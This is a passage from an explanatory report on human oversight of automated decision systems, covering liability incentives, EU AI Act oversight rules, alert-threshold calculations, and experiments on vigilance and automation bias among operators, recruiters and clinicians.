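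An operator who is liable for the harm checks whenever a check is worth its cost to society. However, the maker then has no reason to improve the system, because buyers cannot observe its accuracy and will not pay more for it. If the maker is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but this distorts the operator's incentives to check. An operator with little reputation to lose follows every favourable recommendation unchecked.

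De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be better than maker liability only if it leads the operator to check the system's output. A liable operator checks when the system's reliability is in a middle range. Below this range, the system is too unreliable to use for high-risk decisions, and above it, the operator trusts the system without checking. Maker liability is therefore better at high reliability, because it at least leads the maker to improve the system.

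In one graph by De Chiara and colleagues, which also uses illustrative values, the operator checks when reliability is between about 14% and 89%. An unreliable recommendation is right half the time, so between 57% and 95% of recommendations are correct in this range. At 89% reliability, about 3 uses in 1,000 end in harm. At 90%, the operator no longer checks, and 15 in 1,000 do. Harm doesn't fall back to its earlier level until reliability reaches almost 98%. Stopping checks is still efficient in the model, because they take effort and sometimes block a risky action that would have turned out well.

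Better checking can also weaken the maker's incentive to improve the system. If the operator's checks catch 80% of unreliable recommendations, a liable maker gains only a fifth as much from each improvement in reliability as it would without checks. De Chiara and colleagues show that the system can therefore end up less accurate than it should be when the operator gets better at checking. The EDPS warns that human checks may lead organisations to put off testing, and this weaker incentive is a financial reason they might.

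These results assume that buyers cannot see how accurate the system is. If they can, operator liability produces both the right investment and the right amount of checking. This probably strengthens the case for operator liability for a narrow system, since a buyer can test a benefit rule on a few thousand old files and count the mistakes. Without liability, the maker has no reason to invest and the operator checks only to protect its reputation. The situation is similar when claimants cannot easily challenge a wrong decision.

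### Checks that prevent nothing

A legislature might try to get both benefits by making operators liable only if they fail to check, and makers liable otherwise. De Chiara and colleagues find that this produces more checking than either simple rule, but some of it can be useless. If a court can verify that a check took place but not what it found, and the operator has little reputation to lose, the operator may check only to pass liability to the maker. It may then take the risky action even after finding the recommendation unreliable, so the check prevents no harm. With the same illustrative values, this happens at any reliability up to about 95%.

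Human oversight may fail to help even when it is sincere. *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) used computer simulations to test the common assumption that adding human oversight is a safe choice for complex tasks. A person and a machine together could produce the highest economic utility, but only if combining them improved performance. Otherwise, the pair could do worse than either alone because the gains did not cover the extra costs.

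Zanardelli measured economic utility rather than harm, but an added check can also increase the number of errors. Suppose a reviewer at the benefit agency catches half of all errors but wrongly changes one in 150 correct decisions. With 2,000 decisions a day and an error rate of 5%, the reviewer corrects 50 errors and introduces about 13. At an error rate of 1%, the same reviewer corrects only 10 and still introduces about 13, so claimants would be better off without the review. A check has to become more precise as the system improves, or it will eventually introduce more errors than it corrects.

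### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight directly. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores loan applicants (European Commission, *AI Act*). People must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, in a way that suits each system's risks, autonomy and context (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in the necessary measures or identify measures for the organisation that uses it.

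Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 14 names automation bias, and the provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

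As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

- For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they apply from 2 December 2027.
- For AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.
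- Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, but the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

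Many low-capability systems will remain outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A benefit rule that only compares two income figures is not AI under the Commission's guidelines, yet it can produce as many false debt notices as a trained classifier.

For the systems it covers, Article 14 addresses some lapses better than others. A stop button and a right to override help an overseer who has noticed a problem but would otherwise lack the power to act. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker remedy. In Obidzinski and Oytana's basic model, aware users are as inattentive as unaware ones, and awareness changes only what they will pay for the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be difficult to enforce. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and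 *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

The EDPS offers more practical guidance, which also covers systems based on fixed rules but is not a legal interpretation. It adopts four necessary conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The system must give overseers a means to intervene. Overseers must have the information they need to judge the system's decisions, and enough agency to override it when appropriate. They must also have "fitting intentions", meaning that they actively try to reduce the risks to the people affected.

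The EDPS says that to meet these conditions, organisations should give reviewers enough time for each decision, stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours. Reviewers also need to know that their employer will not punish them for overriding the system. Liability could discourage such punishment by giving the employer a reason to want errors found.

Intentions may be the hardest condition to meet when the loss falls on outsiders. The EDPS describes experiments by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, on how 1,400 professionals used AI recommendations in hiring and lending. Some participants saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that safeguard. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness,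 even when those interests were only implicit.

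## Calculating alert thresholds and where to spend checks

Even a reviewer with good pay, accurate beliefs and plenty of practice cannot read 10,000 decisions a day. An organisation that makes so many needs a detector, often another simple program, to pick out the suspicious ones for staff to check. The catch rate then has three parts:

catch rate = share of faults flagged × share of alerts checked × share of faults recognised during a check

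The pay models covered the last part. The first two depend on how the organisation sets the detector and divides its reviewers' time, and it can calculate much of this in advance.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar, describes how to separate signals from background when the evidence is imperfect. A detector scores how suspicious each decision looks and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. If the decision is faulty, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If the decision is sound, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct rejection.

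Sensitivity here means the share of faulty decisions that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that trigger one. Lowering the threshold raises both, and only better evidence can raise sensitivity without raising the false-alarm rate. A checker that rejected everything would detect every error, so a sensitivity figure means little without the false-alarm rate. For this reason, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) fixes the false-alarm rate before it calculates detection.

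Suppose a benefit agency makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 50 are faulty, and its staff have time to check 200. A detector that flags possible faults has a loose setting and a strict one. If it raises more than 200 alerts, staff pick which ones to check at random. They recognise every fault they check.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
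| Faults flagged | 45 | 35 |
| False alarms | 498 | 100 |
| Total alerts | 543 | 135 |
| Alerts that are real | 8% | 26% |
| Alerts checked | 200 | 135 |
| Faults caught | 17 | 35 |

Staff catch twice as many faults at the strict setting, even though it flags fewer of them, because at the loose setting they spend most of their 200 checks on false alarms.

Alert precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are real. It is low at both settings because sound decisions outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than real ones. If 500 of the 10,000 decisions were faulty, the loose setting would have a precision of 49%. If engineers halved the number of faults from 50 to 25, its precision would fall to about 4%. Reducing faults therefore makes the same detector's alerts less reliable, which gives staff another reason to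 stop reading them.

### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

Let P be the chance that a decision with a given score is faulty. Without an alert, the expected loss is P times the loss from a miss; with one, it is (1 − P) times the loss from a false alarm. An alert gives the lower expected loss when P / (1 − P) is greater than the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

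By Bayes' rule, P / (1 − P) equals the odds of a fault before anyone saw the score, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio measures how many times more common the score is among faulty decisions than among sound ones. The agency should therefore alert when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (cost of false alarm / cost of miss)

where the base rate is the system's error rate. If a false alarm wastes a one-dollar check and a miss costs 150 dollars more than a caught fault, the threshold is 199 × 1/150, or about 1.33. Halving the number of faults would double it.

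*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which concerns computer-security alerts, expresses the rule as a probability threshold: alert when P is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. For the agency, the threshold is 1/151, or 0.66%, far below the 50% cut-off that many classifiers use by default. The rule works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate.

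*Removable Defects* (2026) cites a proof that, for a system of restricted ability, the best detector is a separate function rather than a cut-off that uses the system's own confidence as the score.

The cost rule favors the loose setting over the strict one, which is right if staff can check every alert but wrong if they can make only 200 checks. Moving from strict to loose adds 408 alerts, of which 10 are real. Their average likelihood ratio is 5, well above the rule's threshold of 1.33. If staff check every alert, false alarms and misses cost about 1,250 dollars a day at the loose setting and 2,350 at the strict one. With only 200 checks, the loose setting costs about 5,200 dollars a day. Under the rule, a false alarm costs one dollar, but when the queue is full it also displaces another alert, and checking an average alert in the queue saves about 12 dollars.

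*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) adds two limits to the cost calculation: a maximum number of alerts and a minimum precision. It cites a survey of critical-care physicians in South Korea whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of alerts should be real. At 70% sensitivity, the agency's detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.88% to meet that standard, so even the strict setting narrowly fails.

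### When the loose setting wins

The strict setting catches more faults until staff can make about 422 checks a day. Above that, the loose setting catches more, and with 543 checks it catches all 45 faults that it flags. But staff have to read about 41 of the additional alerts to find one more fault.

The result also depends on the order in which staff check alerts. If they start with the most suspicious, the first 135 alerts at the loose setting are the same ones they would have seen at the strict setting. The other 65 checks find one or two more faults, for a total of about 37. The agency could get this benefit without buying a better detector if its software shows the suspicion scores and staff check alerts in that order.

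A manager might instead ask staff to skim all 543 alerts in the time meant for 200. Each alert then gets 37% of the usual time, and the loose setting is better only if reviewers still recognise at least 78% of the faults they see. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites discouraging evidence from patent offices. When promotions left examiners less time per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. An organisation may not notice such a decline, because it sees only the errors that reviewers catch.

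The best threshold for 200 unranked checks lies between the two settings. If scores follow bell curves consistent with the figures above, a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% produces 200 alerts and catches about 39 faults. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that setting the threshold to fill capacity is best if alerts are the only source of requests for a limited service.

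If people also request the service without an alert, it can be worth sending more alerts than are needed to fill the available places. In an example by Chan and colleagues, 100 people compete for 20 places, which go to requesters at random. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting a place unprompted and a 60% chance after an alert. Alerting the 20 highest-risk people produces 20 requests, 8 of them from people who received no alert. Alerting 30 people produces 25 requests and shifts places towards those at higher risk. Based on their figures, the expected number of people who both need the service and receive it rises from 14.0 with 20 alerts to 14.2 with 30, then falls back to 14.0 with 40. Sending only 10 alerts reduces the expected number much more, to below 10.

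Chan and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to data from a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold. They compared two models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random false one. The model with an AUC of 0.806 outperformed the one with 0.826 by up to 22.8% when each used its best threshold. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that a hospital with limited staff would never use.

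A threshold that suits today's workload can become wrong as volume grows. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) makes this point about clinics with fixed capacity. If the agency's decisions double to 20,000 but it still has only 200 checks, the strict setting produces 269 alerts and staff catch 52 of 100 faults. A tighter threshold would let them catch about 66.

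Daily variation causes a similar problem. In tests on one fraud dataset, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) found that the review workload averaged 46% of incoming events but exceeded a limit of 50% in 41% of the test periods. An agency that plans for the average therefore needs either spare capacity or a good rule for choosing which events to leave unreviewed.

### Dividing reviewers' time

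When checks differ in length and in what they can save, staff should rank them by expected loss averted per minute:

chance of a fault × chance of recognising it × loss if missed / minutes per check

Suppose the agency's ordinary checks take three minutes each. The agency also issues a few large back-dated debts, which each take ten minutes to check and cost 5,000 dollars if wrong. Reviewers recognise every fault in the cases they check.

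| Group of decisions | Chance of a fault | Loss if missed | Loss averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the strict setting | 26% | $150 | $13 |
| Large back-dated debts | 2% | $5,000 | $10 |
| Flagged only at the loose setting | 2.5% | $150 | $1.20 |
| Not flagged at either setting | 0.05% | $150 | $0.03 |

The large debts rank well above the weaker alerts, even though they are slightly less likely to be wrong and take more than three times as long to check. A detector that ranks only by the chance of a fault would wrongly put them below the weaker alerts.

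The agency needs to reserve some checks for a random sample of all decisions, even though these figures imply that it should check only flagged ones. The 0.05% assumes that future faults will resemble those the detector already finds. A software update could introduce a fault that leaves every score unchanged, and staff who read only alerts would never see it.

### How sample size sets detection delay

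Suppose a new fault that the detector cannot pick up causes errors in 1% of decisions. With 50 random checks a day, the chance of finding at least one of these errors on a given day is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. The average wait is 1/0.395, or about 2.5 days, counting the day of discovery as a full day. The chance of finding none in a week is 3%.

| Random checks per day | Average days to find a fault in 10% of decisions | In 1% | In 0.1% |
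|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

The result of this calculation does not depend on how many decisions the agency makes. At fifty checks a day, a 1% fault takes as long to find among 10,000 decisions as among a million, but the larger system does a hundred times as much harm in the meantime.

Staff may also not recognise a new fault from one example, because the agency's ordinary error rate of 0.5% already produces an error about every four days in a daily sample of 50. If staff wait for a second example of the new fault before they investigate, the average delay rises to about 4.5 days. They can shorten the delay by recording the cause of each error, so that two errors with the same unfamiliar cause stand out.

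Reserving 50 of the 200 checks for the sample leaves 150 for alerts. With the threshold adjusted to match, staff catch about two fewer ordinary faults a day, which costs roughly 330 dollars a day. The new fault costs 15,000 dollars a day. If it would otherwise run for 90 days, the sample pays for itself even if such a fault occurs only once in about eleven years.

### A simulation of food-benefit checks

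The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, is a more realistic test of how to divide checks. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is the total of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits. States can reduce it by, for example, having experienced staff check cases before payment.

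Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways to direct those checks, using federal audit records for the 48 contiguous states and Washington, DC:

- **Risk-only review.** A statistical model ranks cases by their chance of an error, and staff search the riskiest ones. Each check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.
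- **Flag-only review.** A language model reads the case documents and flags specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and 80% of its flags are real. Staff spend 5 minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors they review.
- **Combined review.** Staff check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases that have no flags.

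The flagging tool is hypothetical, and a language model is more capable than the narrow systems this report covers. But the results depend on the assumed rates, so a simpler detector with the same rates would produce the same results.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below that threshold, risk-only review 25 and flag-only review 19. In California, flag-only review reached the target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk-only review needed. In Massachusetts, staff using flags ran out of visible errors before reaching the target, so a bigger budget would not have helped. Some errors, such as income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, leave no discrepancy to flag.

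Risk-only review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review where both reached the target. Flag-only review could be cheaper than combined review in Delaware, Mississippi, Nevada, Alabama and Arizona, because it started with the types of error that had cost those states most in the past. However, combined review can continue after the flags run out.

The results depended more on which types of error were visible to the tool than on how reliably it flagged them. The number of jurisdictions that flag-only review brought below the threshold ranged from 14 to 27 when Chohlas-Wood varied which types were visible, but only from 17 to 21 when he varied the share of visible errors flagged from 60% to 100%. Even with risk scores that identified exactly which cases contained an error, risk-only review cost about three times as much as combined review, because staff still had to search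 for the error within each case.

The assumption that 80% of flags are real is optimistic compared with the 8% and 26% in the agency example, and Chohlas-Wood did not vary it separately. A precision of 40% would double the number of flags per real error, which should affect costs in roughly the same way as doubling the time per flag. When he doubled that time, the cost ratio between risk-only and combined review fell from about seven to 4.2. At a precision of 8%, much of the remaining advantage could disappear. A state could measure the actual precision in a small pilot before committing staff to the method.

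### Alarm limits in control rooms

Unlike a debt notice, an alarm about a rising tank level in a refinery can't wait overnight, so guidance for process plants limits how many alarms one operator should receive in ten minutes. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, publishes one of the two main documents, *Alarm Systems* (2024), which is the fourth edition of a guide known as EEMUA 191. The other is ISA-18.2, a standard that the International Society of Automation (ISA) issued in 2009 and updated in 2016, according to ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022). US safety regulators and accident investigators use ISA-18.2 as a yardstick, according to ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms*.

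The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines targets from these and related documents. In steady operation, an operator should receive an average of about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two is poor. No ten-minute period should contain more than ten alarms. A higher rate counts as an alarm flood, and the system should spend less than 1% of its time in that state. Plants have often far exceeded the average target. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) lists industry averages of 900 to 2,000 alarms a day, against a recommended 144.

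The average target gives an operator ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. Hollifield writes in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* that operators can usually handle about 150 alarms a day without neglecting their other duties, and that the most they can manage is about 300. He is a member of the ISA alarm committee and works for a company that sells alarm-management services.

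The limit of ten is based more directly on how long operators need to handle an alarm. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes an analysis of video recordings of operators in simulator training, who needed about 49 seconds per alarm. If operators should be busy for no more than 80% of the time, they need about a minute for each alarm, so they can handle ten in ten minutes.

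Experiments broadly support that limit. Researchers at Louisiana State University trained more than 30 students on a pipeline simulator and measured how quickly and accurately they responded, according to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room*, reported that performance dropped severely between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Performance was flat at one, two, five and ten, according to Control Design's *How to Build a Better Operator*. In later hour-long sessions, however, alarms did not really begin to queue until the rate reached 30.

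The students did as well with ten alarms as with one, so these results offer little support for the much lower average target. That target is better understood as a judgement about how much of an operator's day alarms should take up. An article in Chemical Engineering calls the published targets a reasonable starting point but says more human-factors research is needed to validate them.

The average alarm rate can also be acceptable when the peaks are dangerous. Hollifield describes a week that averaged 138 alarms a day, within the usual target, but included one flood of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and another of 134 in 30 minutes. He counted every alarm beyond ten in ten minutes as likely to go unanswered, and estimated that operators would have missed 182.

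Counting alarms is easier than deciding which ones are useful. EEMUA 191 recommends a questionnaire in which operators sort alarms into five categories, from those that require action to those that are a nuisance. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) tested the questionnaire by giving operators the same simulated alarms in the same order. Agreement was 0.175 among 13 operators in one exercise and 0.196 among 6 operators in another, on a scale where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A plant that wants to calculate alert precision therefore needs a firmer definition of a real alarm. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, offers a basis for one by recommending that every alarm have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

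## Experiments on how well people watch automation

The alert calculations assumed that staff recognise every fault they check, and the pay models assumed a formula for how many faults staff catch. Experiments can measure how many errors people catch, because the researcher plants the errors and knows the total. The most useful experiments also include a group that does the same work without the system, because a person who misses some of the system's errors may still get more right than a person working alone.

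### Time on watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 1943 the British air force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a test that copied the sweep of a radar screen. A pointer moved round a blank white dial one step a second, and the observer had to report each time it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1% of its movements were signals.

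In results Mackworth published in 1948, observers missed about 16% of the skips in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and about 26% in the second half hour, and the rate then rose gradually to 28%. If reviewers at the benefit agency declined in the same way, they would miss about 6 of the day's 40 wrong decisions at first and about 10 later.

Mackworth also tried several variations, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Observers who were waiting for a telephone message while they watched the clock did worse overall, but improved sharply when the message came and urged them to try harder. A second display, which showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone where observers should expect more signals, made no difference. The telephone result is hard to interpret because the call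 both interrupted and encouraged the observers. Klein and Feltmate credit the interruption, and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Later experiments mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on the crews of tanks and similar systems, reports that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. This decline is an average, though, and *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), a US Army research plan, cites an experiment in which 20 to 50% of one group did not decline. Individual scores on visual tasks were also very stable over four weeks, which led the Army to consider selecting people for vigilance jobs.

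Detection does not decline over time in every task. Observers who had to watch between 6 and 36 sources at once got little or no worse over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. For the hospital technician watching 24 heart traces, the number of faults he misses at the start of the shift may therefore matter more than any later decline.

The right remedy depends on the cause of the decline. Observers who can no longer tell a skip from a normal step need rest or a clearer display, while those who still see the difference but want more certainty before reporting it may respond to a change in the penalty for false reports. In a review from the early 1970s, the psychologist John Swets cited more than ten experiments in which observers had not lost sensitivity and about half a dozen in which they had, all of the latter using a version of the clock test. *Vigilance and Target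 Detection* suggests that the growing caution may be sensible, since observers learn during the session how rare signals are.

### Rare errors

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested whether people miss objects more often when those objects are rare. Twelve volunteers looked for a tool among other objects in cluttered artificial pictures, a rough stand-in for airport baggage screening. The researchers changed only how often a tool was present. The last two columns below are calculated from their miss rates.

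| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | Tools per 1,000 pictures | Missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

People missed a much larger share of the tools when tools were rare, but they missed fewer in total. When the frequency of tools fell tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the share missed slightly less than doubled. A better system lets more errors through only if the share missed grows faster than the number of errors shrinks. Rarity alone therefore seems too weak to produce the dangerous middle range in the pay models, so if that range exists, something else must also be reducing effort.

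Some of the misses may also have been mistaken key presses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let people correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They attributed these misses to people who, having pressed "no" dozens of times, pressed it again before they had finished looking. Wolfe and colleagues replied the same year with *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, in which the effect persisted across further experiments. They concluded that people could still see the target as well as before but had become less willing to say "yes".

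That agrees with an older vigilance experiment. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. As it rose, people reported more of the real targets and raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they had simply become more willing to report.

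It is less clear whether practice with frequent errors helps people later, when errors are rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which it did, but the Army plan cites work in which the advantage lasted only while signals stayed frequent. Training reviewers on files full of mistakes may therefore not help them once mistakes become rare.

### Automation that usually works

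Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people an automatic system to rely on, which Mackworth and Wolfe had not done. Their paper, *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, is the usual starting point for research on the subject.

In the first experiment, 24 people without pilot training used a simplified flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults. The participants had to catch the faults it missed. For some groups, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

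People with the variable system caught 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for people with a constant system. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The two constant groups did about equally badly, so the table uses their 33% average for both.

| System | Faults the system corrected | Remaining faults the person caught | Faults nobody corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 33% | 8% |
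| Constant, low reliability | 56% | 33% | 29% |
| Variable | 72% on average | 82% | 5% |

The person and system together left fewer faults uncorrected with the variable system than with the constant system that was more reliable on average. This is evidence that a more reliable system can produce a worse result, but it does not fit the incentive explanation very well. People whose system missed 44% of faults had far more to gain from looking at the gauges than people whose system missed 12.5%, yet they hardly looked harder. Seeing the reliability change kept people alert.

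To match the high-reliability group, a person working without the automatic system would have to catch about 92% of all faults while also steering and managing fuel. That would be hard, so the 87.5% system probably did more good than harm. The 56% system would be worth having only if an unaided person caught fewer than about 71% of faults.

In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. Detection was very efficient, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or variable. The situation of a clerk who only checks notices is closer to this experiment, while that of a clerk who checks them between telephone calls is closer to the first.

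Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, studied an aid that told people what to do, whereas the automatic system in the previous experiment acted on its own. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid, which prompted them when something needed a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the ordinary instruments were always right.

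On the events that the aid did not flag, people with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people who had never had an aid. In other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and people followed it about 65% of the time. The two forms of automation bias are omission errors, in which people miss an event because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which people follow the aid's recommendation despite contrary evidence.

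A strength of this design is that it compares performance on identical events, which rules out the explanations that the missed events were simply hard or that the students were careless in general. But the summary *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* also reports that people with the aid did modestly better than people without it on the events where the aid worked properly.

Whether the aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. Suppose it gives no prompt on 6 events in 100. The 38-point loss on those events means about 2.3 fewer correct responses, which a gain of 2.4 percentage points on the other 94 would offset. If it also gives a wrong instruction on 6 more events, and people without it would never have made those mistakes, the gain on the remaining 88 has to be about 7 points. Skitka and colleagues concluded that people without the aid outperformed those with it on the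 monitoring task. With a much lower failure rate, the result could easily have been reversed.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens argued that false alarms and misses affect people differently. They distinguished compliance, which means responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means continuing with other work while it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, because people learn to doubt the alarm. Misses should reduce reliance, because people learn to check the raw data themselves, and their other work suffers.

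*On the independence of compliance and reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested whether compliance (responding when an alert sounds) is independent of reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while monitoring a system for failures with the help of an automatic alert. Alerts prone to misses affected only reliance, as the theory predicted. But alerts prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more and reduced both compliance and reliance, so people who stop believing an alarm apparently also stop trusting its silence.

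This result complicates the cost rule for alert thresholds, which counted a false alarm as costing the benefit agency one dollar. If false alarms also make people slower to answer real alarms and worse at their other work, one dollar is too low and the best threshold is stricter than the one the rule gives. The experiment does not establish the right figure, which would be hard to do in a short session with students.

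*The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies to find when an imperfect aid is worse than none. On average, people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%, especially when they were busy.

The 70% figure is easy to misuse for systems that look for rare faults. At its loose setting, the benefit agency's detector is right about 95% of the time, because it doesn't flag most of the sound decisions. But only 8% of its alerts are real, so it may be useless to an overloaded team even though its accuracy is well above 70%.

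### Recruiters and clinicians

Students on simulators have no professional habits to protect them, so experiments with people doing versions of their own jobs carry more weight.

In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 résumés with AI recommendations. Dell'Acqua randomly varied the quality of the AI: the better one was right about 85% of the time and the worse one about 75%. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one, who spent longer on each résumé, were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically, and improved as they went along. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

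This experiment is the closest match to the argument that better systems make people try less, and the extra time recruiters spent on each résumé with the worse aid directly supports that explanation. But its main comparison is between two aids, so it shows that recruiters can do better with the worse one, not how much either improves on a recruiter working alone. The effect may also be smaller for benefit notices, because a clerk can check a debt by recalculating it, while an applicant's ability is hard to verify from a résumé.

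Several experiments in medicine have measured the effect of wrong advice. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi et al., 2004) studied a narrow classifier that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Twenty readers examined 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 others examined the same cases without them. Among cancers the software had failed to mark, readers with the software recalled 21% of the patients for further tests, compared with 46% for readers without it. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured the readers who had the software. However, the researchers deliberately chose a set in which the software was wrong about half of the cancers, so the study cannot show whether readers would do better or worse with it in an ordinary clinic.

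In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 US hospital clinicians for a randomised study based on written cases of sudden breathing failure. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

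A bad prediction therefore did about four times as much damage as a good one did good. If a hospital's system behaved like the ordinary model most of the time and like the biased one for the rest, clinicians would be better off without it once the bad share passed about 20%:

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20

Many medical classifiers are wrong less often than that, so on these figures most of them would help a little. The calculation assumes that clinicians don't learn from experience which predictions to distrust, and that all diagnostic mistakes are equally serious.

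Experience protects people only a little against wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. The last column averages the two accuracy figures, weighted in those proportions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the whole set |
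|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% | 71% |

A hospital that accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the most experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The less experienced ones rejected many good suggestions and accepted most of the bad ones, so their review made the results worse. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment compares the radiologists with the supposed AI, not with their own unaided work.

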